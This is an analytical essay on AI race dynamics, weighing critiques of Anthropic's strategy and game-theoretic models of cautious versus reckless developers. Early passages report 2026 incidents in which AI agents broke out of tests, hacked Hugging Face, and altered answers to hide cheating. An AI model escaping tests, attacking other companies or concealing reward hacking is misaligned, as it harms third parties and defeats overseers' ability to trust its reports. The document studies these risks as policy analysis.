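Governments and companies often act only after something has visibly gone wrong, so a developer that prevents small accidents may also delay the rules that would prevent a large one. Suppose two minor incidents happen each year, each with a one-in-four chance of leading to an effective law, and the yearly risk of catastrophe until then is 3%. The chance that catastrophe comes before the law is about 6%. If better safeguards halve the number of incidents but cut the yearly risk only to 2%, the law takes twice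 as long on average, and the chance that catastrophe comes first rises to about 7%. The safeguards help only if they reduce the catastrophic risk by a larger proportion than they reduce the number of minor incidents.

Events in 2026 lend this some support. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated cases of their models breaking out of tests. In the worst of these, by Benton's account, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council about such incidents and described agents that altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

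Yet a careful leader mainly prevents accidents in its own models, not its rivals'. Benton thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to avoid one as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, so its safeguards are unlikely to have prevented most of the accidents that would serve as warnings. People inside a leading company can also give warnings that the public takes seriously. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

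### Making rivals afraid

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement were united by concern about "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). Rivals who see Anthropic this way have a reason to build their own systems, even if they have no complaint about its safeguards.

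Their fear depends on what they expect a winner to do. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) interprets Anthropic's behaviour as a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a pivotal act. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, but a competitor who believed it had one would expect second place to be worth very little.

Suppose first place is worth 100 to a rival and second place 60. If the rival works carefully, it has an even chance of each, worth 80 on average. If it cuts its testing, its chance of coming first rises to 60%, but it runs a 5% risk of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. Cutting testing is then worth 95% of 84, or just under 80, so the rival stays careful. But if it expects the winner to shut everyone else down, second place is worth nothing. Working carefully is then worth 50 and cutting testing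 57, so the rival cuts its testing.

Several signatories build AI. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs River AI, Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and George Hotz runs the tiny corp. Their signatures show that some developers distrust Anthropic, but not that distrust led any of them to enter the field or work faster.

Anthropic is a better example, because its founders left OpenAI believing that it paid too little attention to safety. Bengio is another. He thinks no company is ready to build AI safely, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio says that it answers to no shareholders and is running a different race. So distrust can produce careful entrants, although Anthropic's history suggests that they may end up racing for the frontier too.

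Governments may respond more strongly to a dominant developer than companies do. Bengio recalls the 1946 American offer to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. But a Chinese government would probably want its own advanced AI whichever American company led, so one firm's dominance adds only a little to its existing fear of the United States. Zarkesh makes the narrower and more plausible complaint that a leading company makes an agreement harder to reach when it speaks of China as an enemy.

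### When staying ahead feels like a duty

The most original argument in Zarkesh's letter is that belief in a careful leader can make that leader less willing to adopt safety measures. He accepts that Anthropic's founders sincerely thought the world would be better off if the people building very powerful AI understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. But anyone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so a safety measure that makes it lose ground can seem harmful. Zarkesh became disturbed by how strong the case for such a measure had to be.

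In a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic's staff think the risk of catastrophe is 10% if their company leads and 20% if a rival does, and that they have a 60% chance of leading. The overall risk is then 14%. A new precaution would cut their own risk to 8% but reduce their chance of leading to 40%. The overall risk would rise to 15.2%, so they would reject it. If they thought a rival's risk was only 12%, the same precaution would reduce the overall risk from 10.8% to 10.4%, and they would adopt it.

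The reasoning is sound if the staff have judged their rivals correctly. Zarkesh doubts that they can, because the justification for their own work depends on the answer. The more charitable Anthropic becomes towards its competitors, he writes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds". He thinks individuals are affected too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He says he did not recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

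He sees the effect in the company's history. By his account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capability research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He adds that it has weakened safety policies under competitive pressure, for example by dropping a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

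A convenient belief can still be true. Coxon, who also worked at OpenAI, says that many people there have not grasped what is at stake. Zarkesh, after hundreds of conversations outside Anthropic, found that its competitors had come to share many of its concerns. Zarkesh may be biased too, since someone who has resigned would like to think he was right to leave. Neither man's impression can settle how dangerous OpenAI would be if it were in the lead, and most of the calculation depends on that.

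Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and the precedents it has set for transparency. He lists recent sacrifices, including delaying a training run, bringing in outside evaluators and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. These suggest that the company will sometimes give up ground, which is compatible with his claim that its bar for doing so is too high.

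Zarkesh expects the main damage to come when developers try to agree on a slower pace. In November OpenAI published its models' *perplexity* losses, a measure of how well they predict text. Companies normally keep these figures secret, and OpenAI had no promise that others would publish theirs. Zarkesh calls it "a true olive branch", because a shared measure of progress could be the basis for an agreement. He concedes that OpenAI may prefer this measure for competitive reasons, and that it is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But every measure has flaws, so he fears that a company that thinks badly of its competitors will always find a good reason to refuse.

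According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, Zarkesh complains that Dario Amodei devoted only one sentence of an essay to OpenAI's disclosure. He argues that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence. He wants Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to talk more.

This is a stronger objection to Anthropic's hopes for joint pacing than to its race to the top. Amodei's hiring example works through competition, so rivals don't have to like or trust Anthropic. But an agreement to slow down requires each side to believe the other will keep its word when the evidence is unclear.

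### Two different complaints

Only the complaint that a developer provokes others to take risks directly supports the invitation view, and that complaint can be true even if the developer runs its own systems carefully. Most of Anthropic's prominent critics argue instead that the company itself is unsafe, which could be true without making any other developer behave worse.

The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

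The statement is hard to read as a complaint about speed because its signatories disagree about speed. They include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and several leaders of groups that want to pause AI development, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon is unlikely to object that Anthropic makes its rivals move faster. People with such different aims can agree that a company is misleading the public or gathering too much power, but their agreement is little evidence of the company's effect on other developers.

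Nate Soares, who signed the statement as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a moral argument that would stand even if Anthropic had no influence on its rivals. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says that AI leaders excuse themselves by claiming they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He is unsure whether that could ever justify building something that threatens everyone, but he is confident that anyone who takes on the task also takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

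Coxon wrote that neither of his former employers is acting responsibly and that they are "gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that he said Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no competitor would be as responsible. This is close to Zarkesh's account of how good intentions keep a company racing, though Coxon mainly accuses the companies of imposing the risk themselves. Amodei suggested in a television interview that Anthropic was not Coxon's main concern, but Soares notes that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

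Anthropic replied to Coxon that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This may be true without answering him, because the whole industry's safeguards may be inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic looks good if operational excellence and concern for the future are enough to solve it, but the outlook is grim whoever leads if the problem goes well beyond what Anthropic's methods can handle.

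In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asks staff to leave because, he argues, safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with shipping the next model. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, chiefly their access to information and resources. He also writes that each American company claims that only it would deploy self-improving AI morally, and he rejects all of these claims.

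If several companies reason as Bengio describes, they cannot all be right, and each one's confidence gives the others a reason to hurry. But Holden Karnofsky's worry still applies: if safety staff left en masse, the companies would hire replacements who care less about safety. Bengio's advice makes most sense if safety staff achieve little where they are, or if their leaving would persuade governments to act.

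### Does safety research slow only the careful?

Some people who want more AI regulation argue that even good safety research could put a reckless developer in the lead. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Developers with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
3. Reckless developers are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
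4. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt more of the new safety measures that researchers propose.

Suppose researchers show that a new test is necessary, and it adds two weeks to each six-month development cycle. If only the careful company adopts it, that company will be twelve weeks behind the reckless one after three years, which is more than the gap between the leading American developers today. If a lead also brings more investment and better AI research tools, as the first premise implies, the gap keeps widening. A law that required both companies to run the test would not change which one is ahead.

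The first premise has not held reliably so far. Google fell behind and then recovered within weeks of releasing Gemini 4, and distillation helps followers more than leaders. Recursive self-improvement could make the premise true, because the developer with the best AI would then have the best system for doing AI research.

The evidence for the second premise is better, but mixed. By Amodei's account, the delay to the Mythos-class models probably lost Anthropic much of its lead. Yet Anthropic remains at or near the front, so the disadvantages of caution have not yet outweighed the company's other advantages. The kind of research also matters, because work that uncovers a new danger tends to add a precaution, while work that makes an existing precaution easier to apply speeds up the careful company and makes the reckless one more likely to adopt it.

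The third premise is nearly true by definition if both developers are equally capable, but it can be false when the reckless one is far behind.

The fourth premise is plausible for expensive measures that customers never notice, but doubtful for measures that prevent public embarrassment. If an AI system attacks another company, its maker has commercial and legal reasons to improve, whether or not the maker worries about extinction. CA23, who is generally critical of Anthropic's strategy, thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If so, some less careful developers also adopt safety measures voluntarily, though unevenly.

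The premises support a narrower conclusion than their proponents draw. Costly safety measures can weaken a careful leader if rivals are close, if the measures bring no commercial benefit, and if no law requires them. The careful company would then lose its lead without having provoked anyone, and any influence that came with it would pass to a developer that had skipped those measures.

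## What race models say about one cautious developer among several

How much one developer's caution reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on which developers can cause one. If only the winner of the race can, having a careful winner matters a great deal. If any developer can, a reckless rival may still cause a catastrophe after a careful developer wins. Economists and political scientists have modelled AI races under both assumptions and reached different conclusions.

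In these models, each developer chooses how careful to be, and being more careful lowers its chance of winning. The modeller looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. The models leave out most of the differences between real companies, so they are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for estimating how large the risk is.

### When only the winner can cause a catastrophe

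*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. The losers' AI does no harm.

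A team that wins safely gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − η, where η, the *enmity* between the teams, measures how much the loser minds losing. If η is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the loser as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives the laggard an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − η)*s*. It will therefore accept second place as long as η*s* is no greater than Δ, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/η, up to the maximum of 1, without losing the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same solution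 as a special case of a broader model.

With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A lead of 0.9 or more makes the leader perfectly safe, while two evenly matched teams abandon safety altogether. Disaster therefore becomes less likely as the lead widens, which supports the deterrence view only for a leader that is well ahead. The leader in this model cares about safety no more than the laggard does, and is more careful only because its lead allows it to be.

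A leader that cared more about safety could make things worse. If the leader in the example chose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.35, which it would much prefer to losing and getting a payoff of 0.08. The chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 65%. With a perfectly safe leader, the chance would be only 45%, because the laggard cuts only as much safety as it must and could win with a level of 0.55. No real company could judge so precisely how much safety to cut, but the example shows how caution can make a leader lose the race without making the winner careful.

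According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. In one version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, only that each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each of *n* teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(*n*η), capped at 1, where η is enmity. If μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, two teams choose 0.8 and three choose 0.53, so a third team raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 47%. A team benefits from its own safety only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely. An incumbent that kept the third team out would make this race much safer.

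### What rivals know about the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that giving teams more information can raise the chance of disaster. If capabilities range up to 3 and enmity is still 0.9, two teams that know neither team's capability are both perfectly safe. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 13%. If each also knows its rival's, it is 27%. Teams that know neither capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them. Teams that know only their own cut corners when they are weak, but weak teams seldom win. When two teams know they are level, both have a strong reason to cut corners, so the winner is likely to have done so.

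Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on the best performer always winning. In their model, the team with lower performance can still win. The chance that team 1 beats team 2 is e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the teams' performances and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a performance advantage of 0.2, team 1 wins 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by less, so both teams are more careful. In the main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because a team that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

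Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he did not show the missiles. American officials believed they were far behind and hurried to build their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, revealed a small but real Soviet lead, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. The examples fit the model, but they were picked to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

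The leading AI developers publish test scores and release new models within weeks of one another, so they know their capabilities are close. In the race model, this is the most dangerous situation if small advantages decide the race. Small advantages mostly don't decide it today, because many apps use several companies' models and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next release. Recursive self-improvement could change that by turning a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one.

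The result also complicates Zarkesh's praise for OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity losses. Publishing such figures could encourage companies to cut corners if it reveals that two of them are level. But Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out agreements between rivals, and Zarkesh's main hope is that disclosure will make such agreements possible.

### Racing even when winning is a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes "doom" but delays the AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which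 raises both the pace of development and the risk of doom.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though building AGI now has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, everyone loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 80, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while others continue still expects to lose 120. If it stays in with a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose about 107, so it keeps racing.

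The model gives some support to the case for a cautious leader. It implies that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work. A rival under less pressure can move some resources to safety without losing as much of its chance of winning. But Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, which gives rivals some reason to doubt any new promise.

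In the model, a cautious public project could also help in some circumstances, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. Of the cases in these models, this is the closest to the founding of Anthropic, because a careful newcomer joins an existing race. But another competitor raises the risk, so the newcomer helps only if its caution outweighs that effect. A government can pay for a slow project indefinitely, whereas Anthropic has to attract customers and investors, so it is doubtful how far the result applies to a private company.

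Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it lowers or raises the risk depends on the market. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources are more likely to lower the risk when there are few firms, because the firms then spend more on safety as well as on speed. The investment that a successful leader attracts to the whole industry might therefore reduce the risk if there are three firms but increase it if there are ten.

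Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe may not discourage racing. Two developers each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*, the AI is safe with probability *q*, and a safe AI is worth *V* to whoever deployed it. A catastrophe costs each developer *D*. In the simplest case, the developer in second place gets no share of the prize:

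- Deploying first is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − *q*)*D*.

The loss from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and each developer prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*q*. If *I* is 10 and *q* is 80%, each prefers to go first for any prize above 12.5, whether the loss is 100 or 1,000. Considered on its own, deployment would be worthwhile only for a prize above 37.5 if the loss were 100, or above 262.5 if it were 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

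The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy if the first developer waits. If waiting could mean that nobody deploys, it would offer some protection, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published in 2025 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, the developers choose before the race is under way, and both can hold back if the danger of misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that in a race with many rounds, two firms may also restrain each other by threatening to speed up if the other does. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes the possibility that a company may prefer to go second so that it can learn from a rival's mistakes.

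Tan's most relevant result is that a developer who thinks it is safer than its rivals has two reasons to go first: it wins the prize, and it spares the world a more dangerous AI. Tan calls the second gain the "saviour premium", which equals the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, times the difference in safety. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 75%. If *D* is 100, the premium lowers the smallest prize that would tempt the developer to go first from 12.5 to 6.25. If *D* is 200, it would go first even for a prize worth nothing. The pressure to go first is therefore greatest on those who fear a catastrophe most. This is close to Zarkesh's complaint that people who trust Anthropic feel obliged to keep it ahead.

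Going first is a good decision if the developer is right about its rival and loses no safety by hurrying. In Tan's model, however, safety depends on time spent on research. If a certain amount of time gives an 80% chance of a safe AI, half that time gives about 55%. A developer that halved its research time would therefore lose about 25 percentage points of safety, five times the advantage it was trying to protect.

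The same formula also implies, though Tan does not discuss it, that a developer that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to wait, and that this reason would grow with the size of the catastrophe. So a cautious leader could discourage others by convincing them that it is safer. That may be difficult while, as Bengio complains, each American company claims to be the safer one.

### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

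A losing company's AI could also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making the risk depend partly on the loser's safety. In one case, two teams know nothing about their capabilities, μ is 1.44, enmity is 0.9 and the best performer is certain to win. The chance of disaster is 20% if only the winner's safety counts and 56% if the loser's counts equally. When both teams' safety counts, each team gets only part of the benefit of its own safety, so it provides less. When teams know something about their capabilities, the likely loser also tends to be less careful.

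Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. They find that a state that cares a great deal chooses less safety against a reckless rival than against an equally cautious one.

Polborn takes this to its limit. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each of *N* developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, for example how much it lets an AI do without supervision. Call this looseness *x*. Looser technology is more powerful, but there is an unknown level beyond which it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so only the loosest developer's choice affects the risk. If F(*x*) is the probability that *x* is past that level, developer *i* expects to get

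[1 − F(*x*_max)] × (*x*ᵢ^α / Σ*x*ⱼ^α) × πᵢ − F(*x*_max).

*x*_max is the loosest choice any developer makes, and πᵢ is the value of winning to developer *i*, on a scale where surviving without winning is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. The fraction in the middle is developer *i*'s chance of winning if everyone survives. The higher α is, the more the contest favours the loosest technology.

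In this model, a developer with stricter safety standards than its least strict rival can relax them slightly without adding to the risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. It therefore keeps relaxing them until it matches that rival. In equilibrium, all developers have the same standards, and how strict those are depends only on the developer that most wants to win. A leader's concern about catastrophe affects the outcome only by changing what the most reckless developer wants or by removing that developer from the race.

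For the developers to stop at some level short of complete recklessness, the following must hold:

((*N* − 1)/*N*²) × (π/(1 + π/*N*)) × α ≤ ε.

Here π is the value for the most reckless developer, and ε measures how dangerous it is to loosen further. If loosening by 1% would cut the chance of survival by 2%, for instance from 60% to 58.8%, ε is 2. The left side represents the temptation to loosen a little more than everyone else, and the right side represents the extra danger of doing so.

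Whether an extra competitor makes developers more careful depends on the size of the prize, π. A developer with a π of 0.1 would accept at most a 1% risk of catastrophe for a 10% chance of winning. At that value, the left side falls from 0.024α with two developers to 0.016α with five, so developers become more careful as their number grows. This is because a slightly looser technology is less likely to be enough to win against many rivals. With a π of 10, the left side rises from 0.42α with two developers to 0.54α with four, then slips to 0.53α with five. Here the extra rivals reduce what each developer expects to win by surviving, so it has less to lose from a catastrophe. A third developer increases recklessness only if π is above 1, a fourth only if it is above 5, and a fifth only if it is above 11.

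Polborn thinks that almost everyone would have a π below 1 if the catastrophe were the end of the world. That seems right for someone who could live comfortably with second place. But π compares the gain from winning with the loss from a catastrophe, so it also rises when losing is nearly as bad as a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a frightened rival, first place was worth 100 and second place 60, so π was about 0.7. If the rival expected the winner to treat it so badly that second place was worth only 9, its π would be about 10.

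If the risk increases in proportion to looseness and α is 3, raising π from 0.1 to 10 increases the chance of catastrophe with two developers from about 7% to 56%. The number of developers matters much less. With π at 10, going from two to four adds six percentage points. So if rivals fear a dominant company, that fear could increase the risk more than keeping a few of them out reduces it.

The effect also depends on which developer the leader deters. On the same assumptions, four developers with a π of 0.1 and a fifth with a π of 1 produce about a 29% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 5% if the leader drives out the reckless developer, but rises slightly, to 31%, if it drives out a cautious one. Incumbents most easily deter ordinary commercial companies, so the second outcome is a real possibility.

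### When every developer adds to the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which every laboratory adds to the total risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival to a commercial prize by 2.5.

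Gan takes a few of his starting figures, including the length of the race and its danger, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose most of the rest himself and offers the results as illustrations, not estimates. In his model, three equal laboratories each put half of their computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. A rule that set the pace for all three in their joint interest would cut that chance to about 6%.

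If only one laboratory adopts that pace, which means almost stopping capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop of 18 percentage points is about a quarter of the drop under the common rule. About 14 of the points come from the careful laboratory's own restraint, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted. The other four or so come from its influence on them.

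The result may overstate the benefit of unilateral caution, because the model gives each laboratory its own fixed supply of computing power. If some of the careful laboratory's resources went to its rivals, as Karnofsky would expect, the benefit would be smaller.

When one laboratory holds back, its rivals do not always slow down. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes them more careful. But if none of them is yet a favourite, speeding up also improves their chances by more than before, which encourages them to hurry. For a small amount of restraint in a race between *N* laboratories, Gan finds that the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a surviving laboratory would have without it. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, with four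 8 times, and with five 15 times, so a cautious developer can rely less on its rivals to follow when it has more of them.

More laboratories also make this race more dangerous. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. This contradicts Polborn's result for small prizes, partly because in Gan's model a laboratory always reduces the total danger by slowing down, even if it is not the most reckless. With more laboratories, each one accounts for a smaller share of that danger and has less reason to slow down.

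If rivals copied a leader's spending on safety but not its pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall, but more capability research would offset part of the benefit. When all three laboratories in the model spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Gan compares this with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

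The model also implies that spillover can slow a race. If every laboratory immediately published every capability finding, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real spillover is partial and late, so it helps followers keep up but still leaves the leader something to gain by racing. As Gan points out, published findings also reach foreign rivals.

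### Which assumption fits frontier AI

The results in *Racing to the Precipice* depend on one AI determining the outcome for everyone. This could happen if the first developer to reach some level of capability could stop the others or protect the world from their mistakes. So far no developer has had such an advantage. Developers can also be dangerous without winning the race, and the models that broke out of tests in 2026 came from more than one company.

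Polborn's assumption fits deliberate misuse best. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards, so Claude's stricter safeguards would not stop them. But the prediction that all developers end up with equally loose safeguards has not come true. Anthropic has kept its strict biological safeguards and is still at or near the front. Loose safeguards are evidently only one of many things that make a model competitive, and some customers may prefer a stricter model.

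Adding up the companies' risks, as Gan does, is more realistic for accidents and loss of control, because each company trains and tests its own models and could have its own serious failure. But the risks overlap, since the companies use similar methods and a flaw that makes one model dangerous may well be present in the others. The more the risks overlap, the closer the situation comes to Polborn's single hidden threshold, and the less one company's restraint can achieve.

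Tan's assumptions suit a final, decisive deployment better than the present market. Companies now release a series of models, can change course after a bad one, and can make a lot of money in second or third place. That should keep the prize for winning modest and leave developers some reason to be careful. These incentives could change quickly if developers came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the first to achieve recursive self-improvement would win everything.

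Adding up the dangers from each developer is therefore the best single description of the field in December 2026, with misuse as the main exception. The laboratories in Gan's model are identical and choose one pace for the whole race, so the model describes a careful company among equals, which is roughly Anthropic's position, rather than a dominant one. One of three such companies can remove at most about a third of the hazard through its own restraint, and the rest depends on its rivals.

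## How rivals react when the leader pulls ahead or slows down

News that the leader has pulled ahead could make one follower hurry and another give up, depending on how far behind each is. Theorists have tried to work out which followers become reckless, and in 2026 researchers tested some of these ideas on people and language models. The pauses and calls for restraint that year also provide a few real cases, all of them brief.

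### How far behind is dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two hostile states that each want to be first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may rise by a level each turn. It can wait until it knows more, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Extra power improves a state's chance of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. States have a reason to wait because at the top level of knowledge the technology always works and never causes a disaster.

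A developer that is behind and expects to lose if it waits may prefer to gamble on immature technology. Suppose, as an invented example, that it rates the harm to itself as 100 for a disaster, 60 for losing and 0 for winning. If using the technology now gives it a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the expected harm is 10 + 0.7 × 60, or 52. Waiting means a harm of 60, so it gambles. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5%, the expected harm of gambling rises to 61 and it waits. It also waits if its chance of winning is still 20% but it rates losing at only 30, because the expected harm of gambling is then 31.

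In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the most dangerous follower badly wants to avoid losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. If it catches up, the risk falls, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. A less hostile or less capable follower avoids the risky technology while it is behind and starts using it once it has caught up. With such a follower, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one.

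This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which two evenly matched teams that know each other's capability abandon safety altogether. In that paper, the best performer wins at once and nobody gains by waiting. Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge grows over time, so two evenly matched rivals can each hope to win later with a safer technology. Frontier AI currently seems closer to the second case, since companies release a new model every few weeks and learn from each one.

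Stafford and colleagues also find that a three-player race can be safer with two leaders and one laggard than with either a three-way tie or a single leader and two laggards. This holds when hostility and the laggards' chances of winning are both moderate. The American field in late 2026 resembles the case with two leaders. But the model is about states seeking a decisive advantage, and Google has less reason to take risks than a government that expects its rival to dominate it.

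The model implies that a lead helps most when it is large enough to make followers give up. A smaller lead over a hostile follower could be worse than none. Stafford and colleagues suspect that corner-cutting would peak just before a follower drops out, although they did not model this. They also warn against trying to engineer the gap between great powers and suggest that reducing hostility may work better. In their model, greater hostility never lowers the risk.

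They also have a result that should worry a leader that shares its safety research. When hostility is fairly low, neither the leader nor the laggard uses its most powerful technology if each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If researchers cut that chance to just under 17%, both sides start using the technology at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce that risk. When hostility is high, the rivals would tolerate more danger anyway, so safety research is more likely to help straight away. A careful developer that gives away a partial fix could therefore encourage a cautious follower to deploy, while doing little to change the behaviour of a reckless one that would have deployed anyway.

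### When a leader can afford to stop

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race between two firms that can continue indefinitely. Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest possible. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the *capability frontier* is the leading firm's capability. The *safety threshold* represents the level of capability that alignment researchers and institutions can handle, and it advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the yearly risk of a disaster depends on the gap between the two, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

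A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, it grows at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Keeping pace is an equilibrium if

λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The risk rises as racing firms move further beyond the threshold. The *effective hazard*, λ_eff, is the constant yearly risk that would make racing just as unattractive as this rising risk does.

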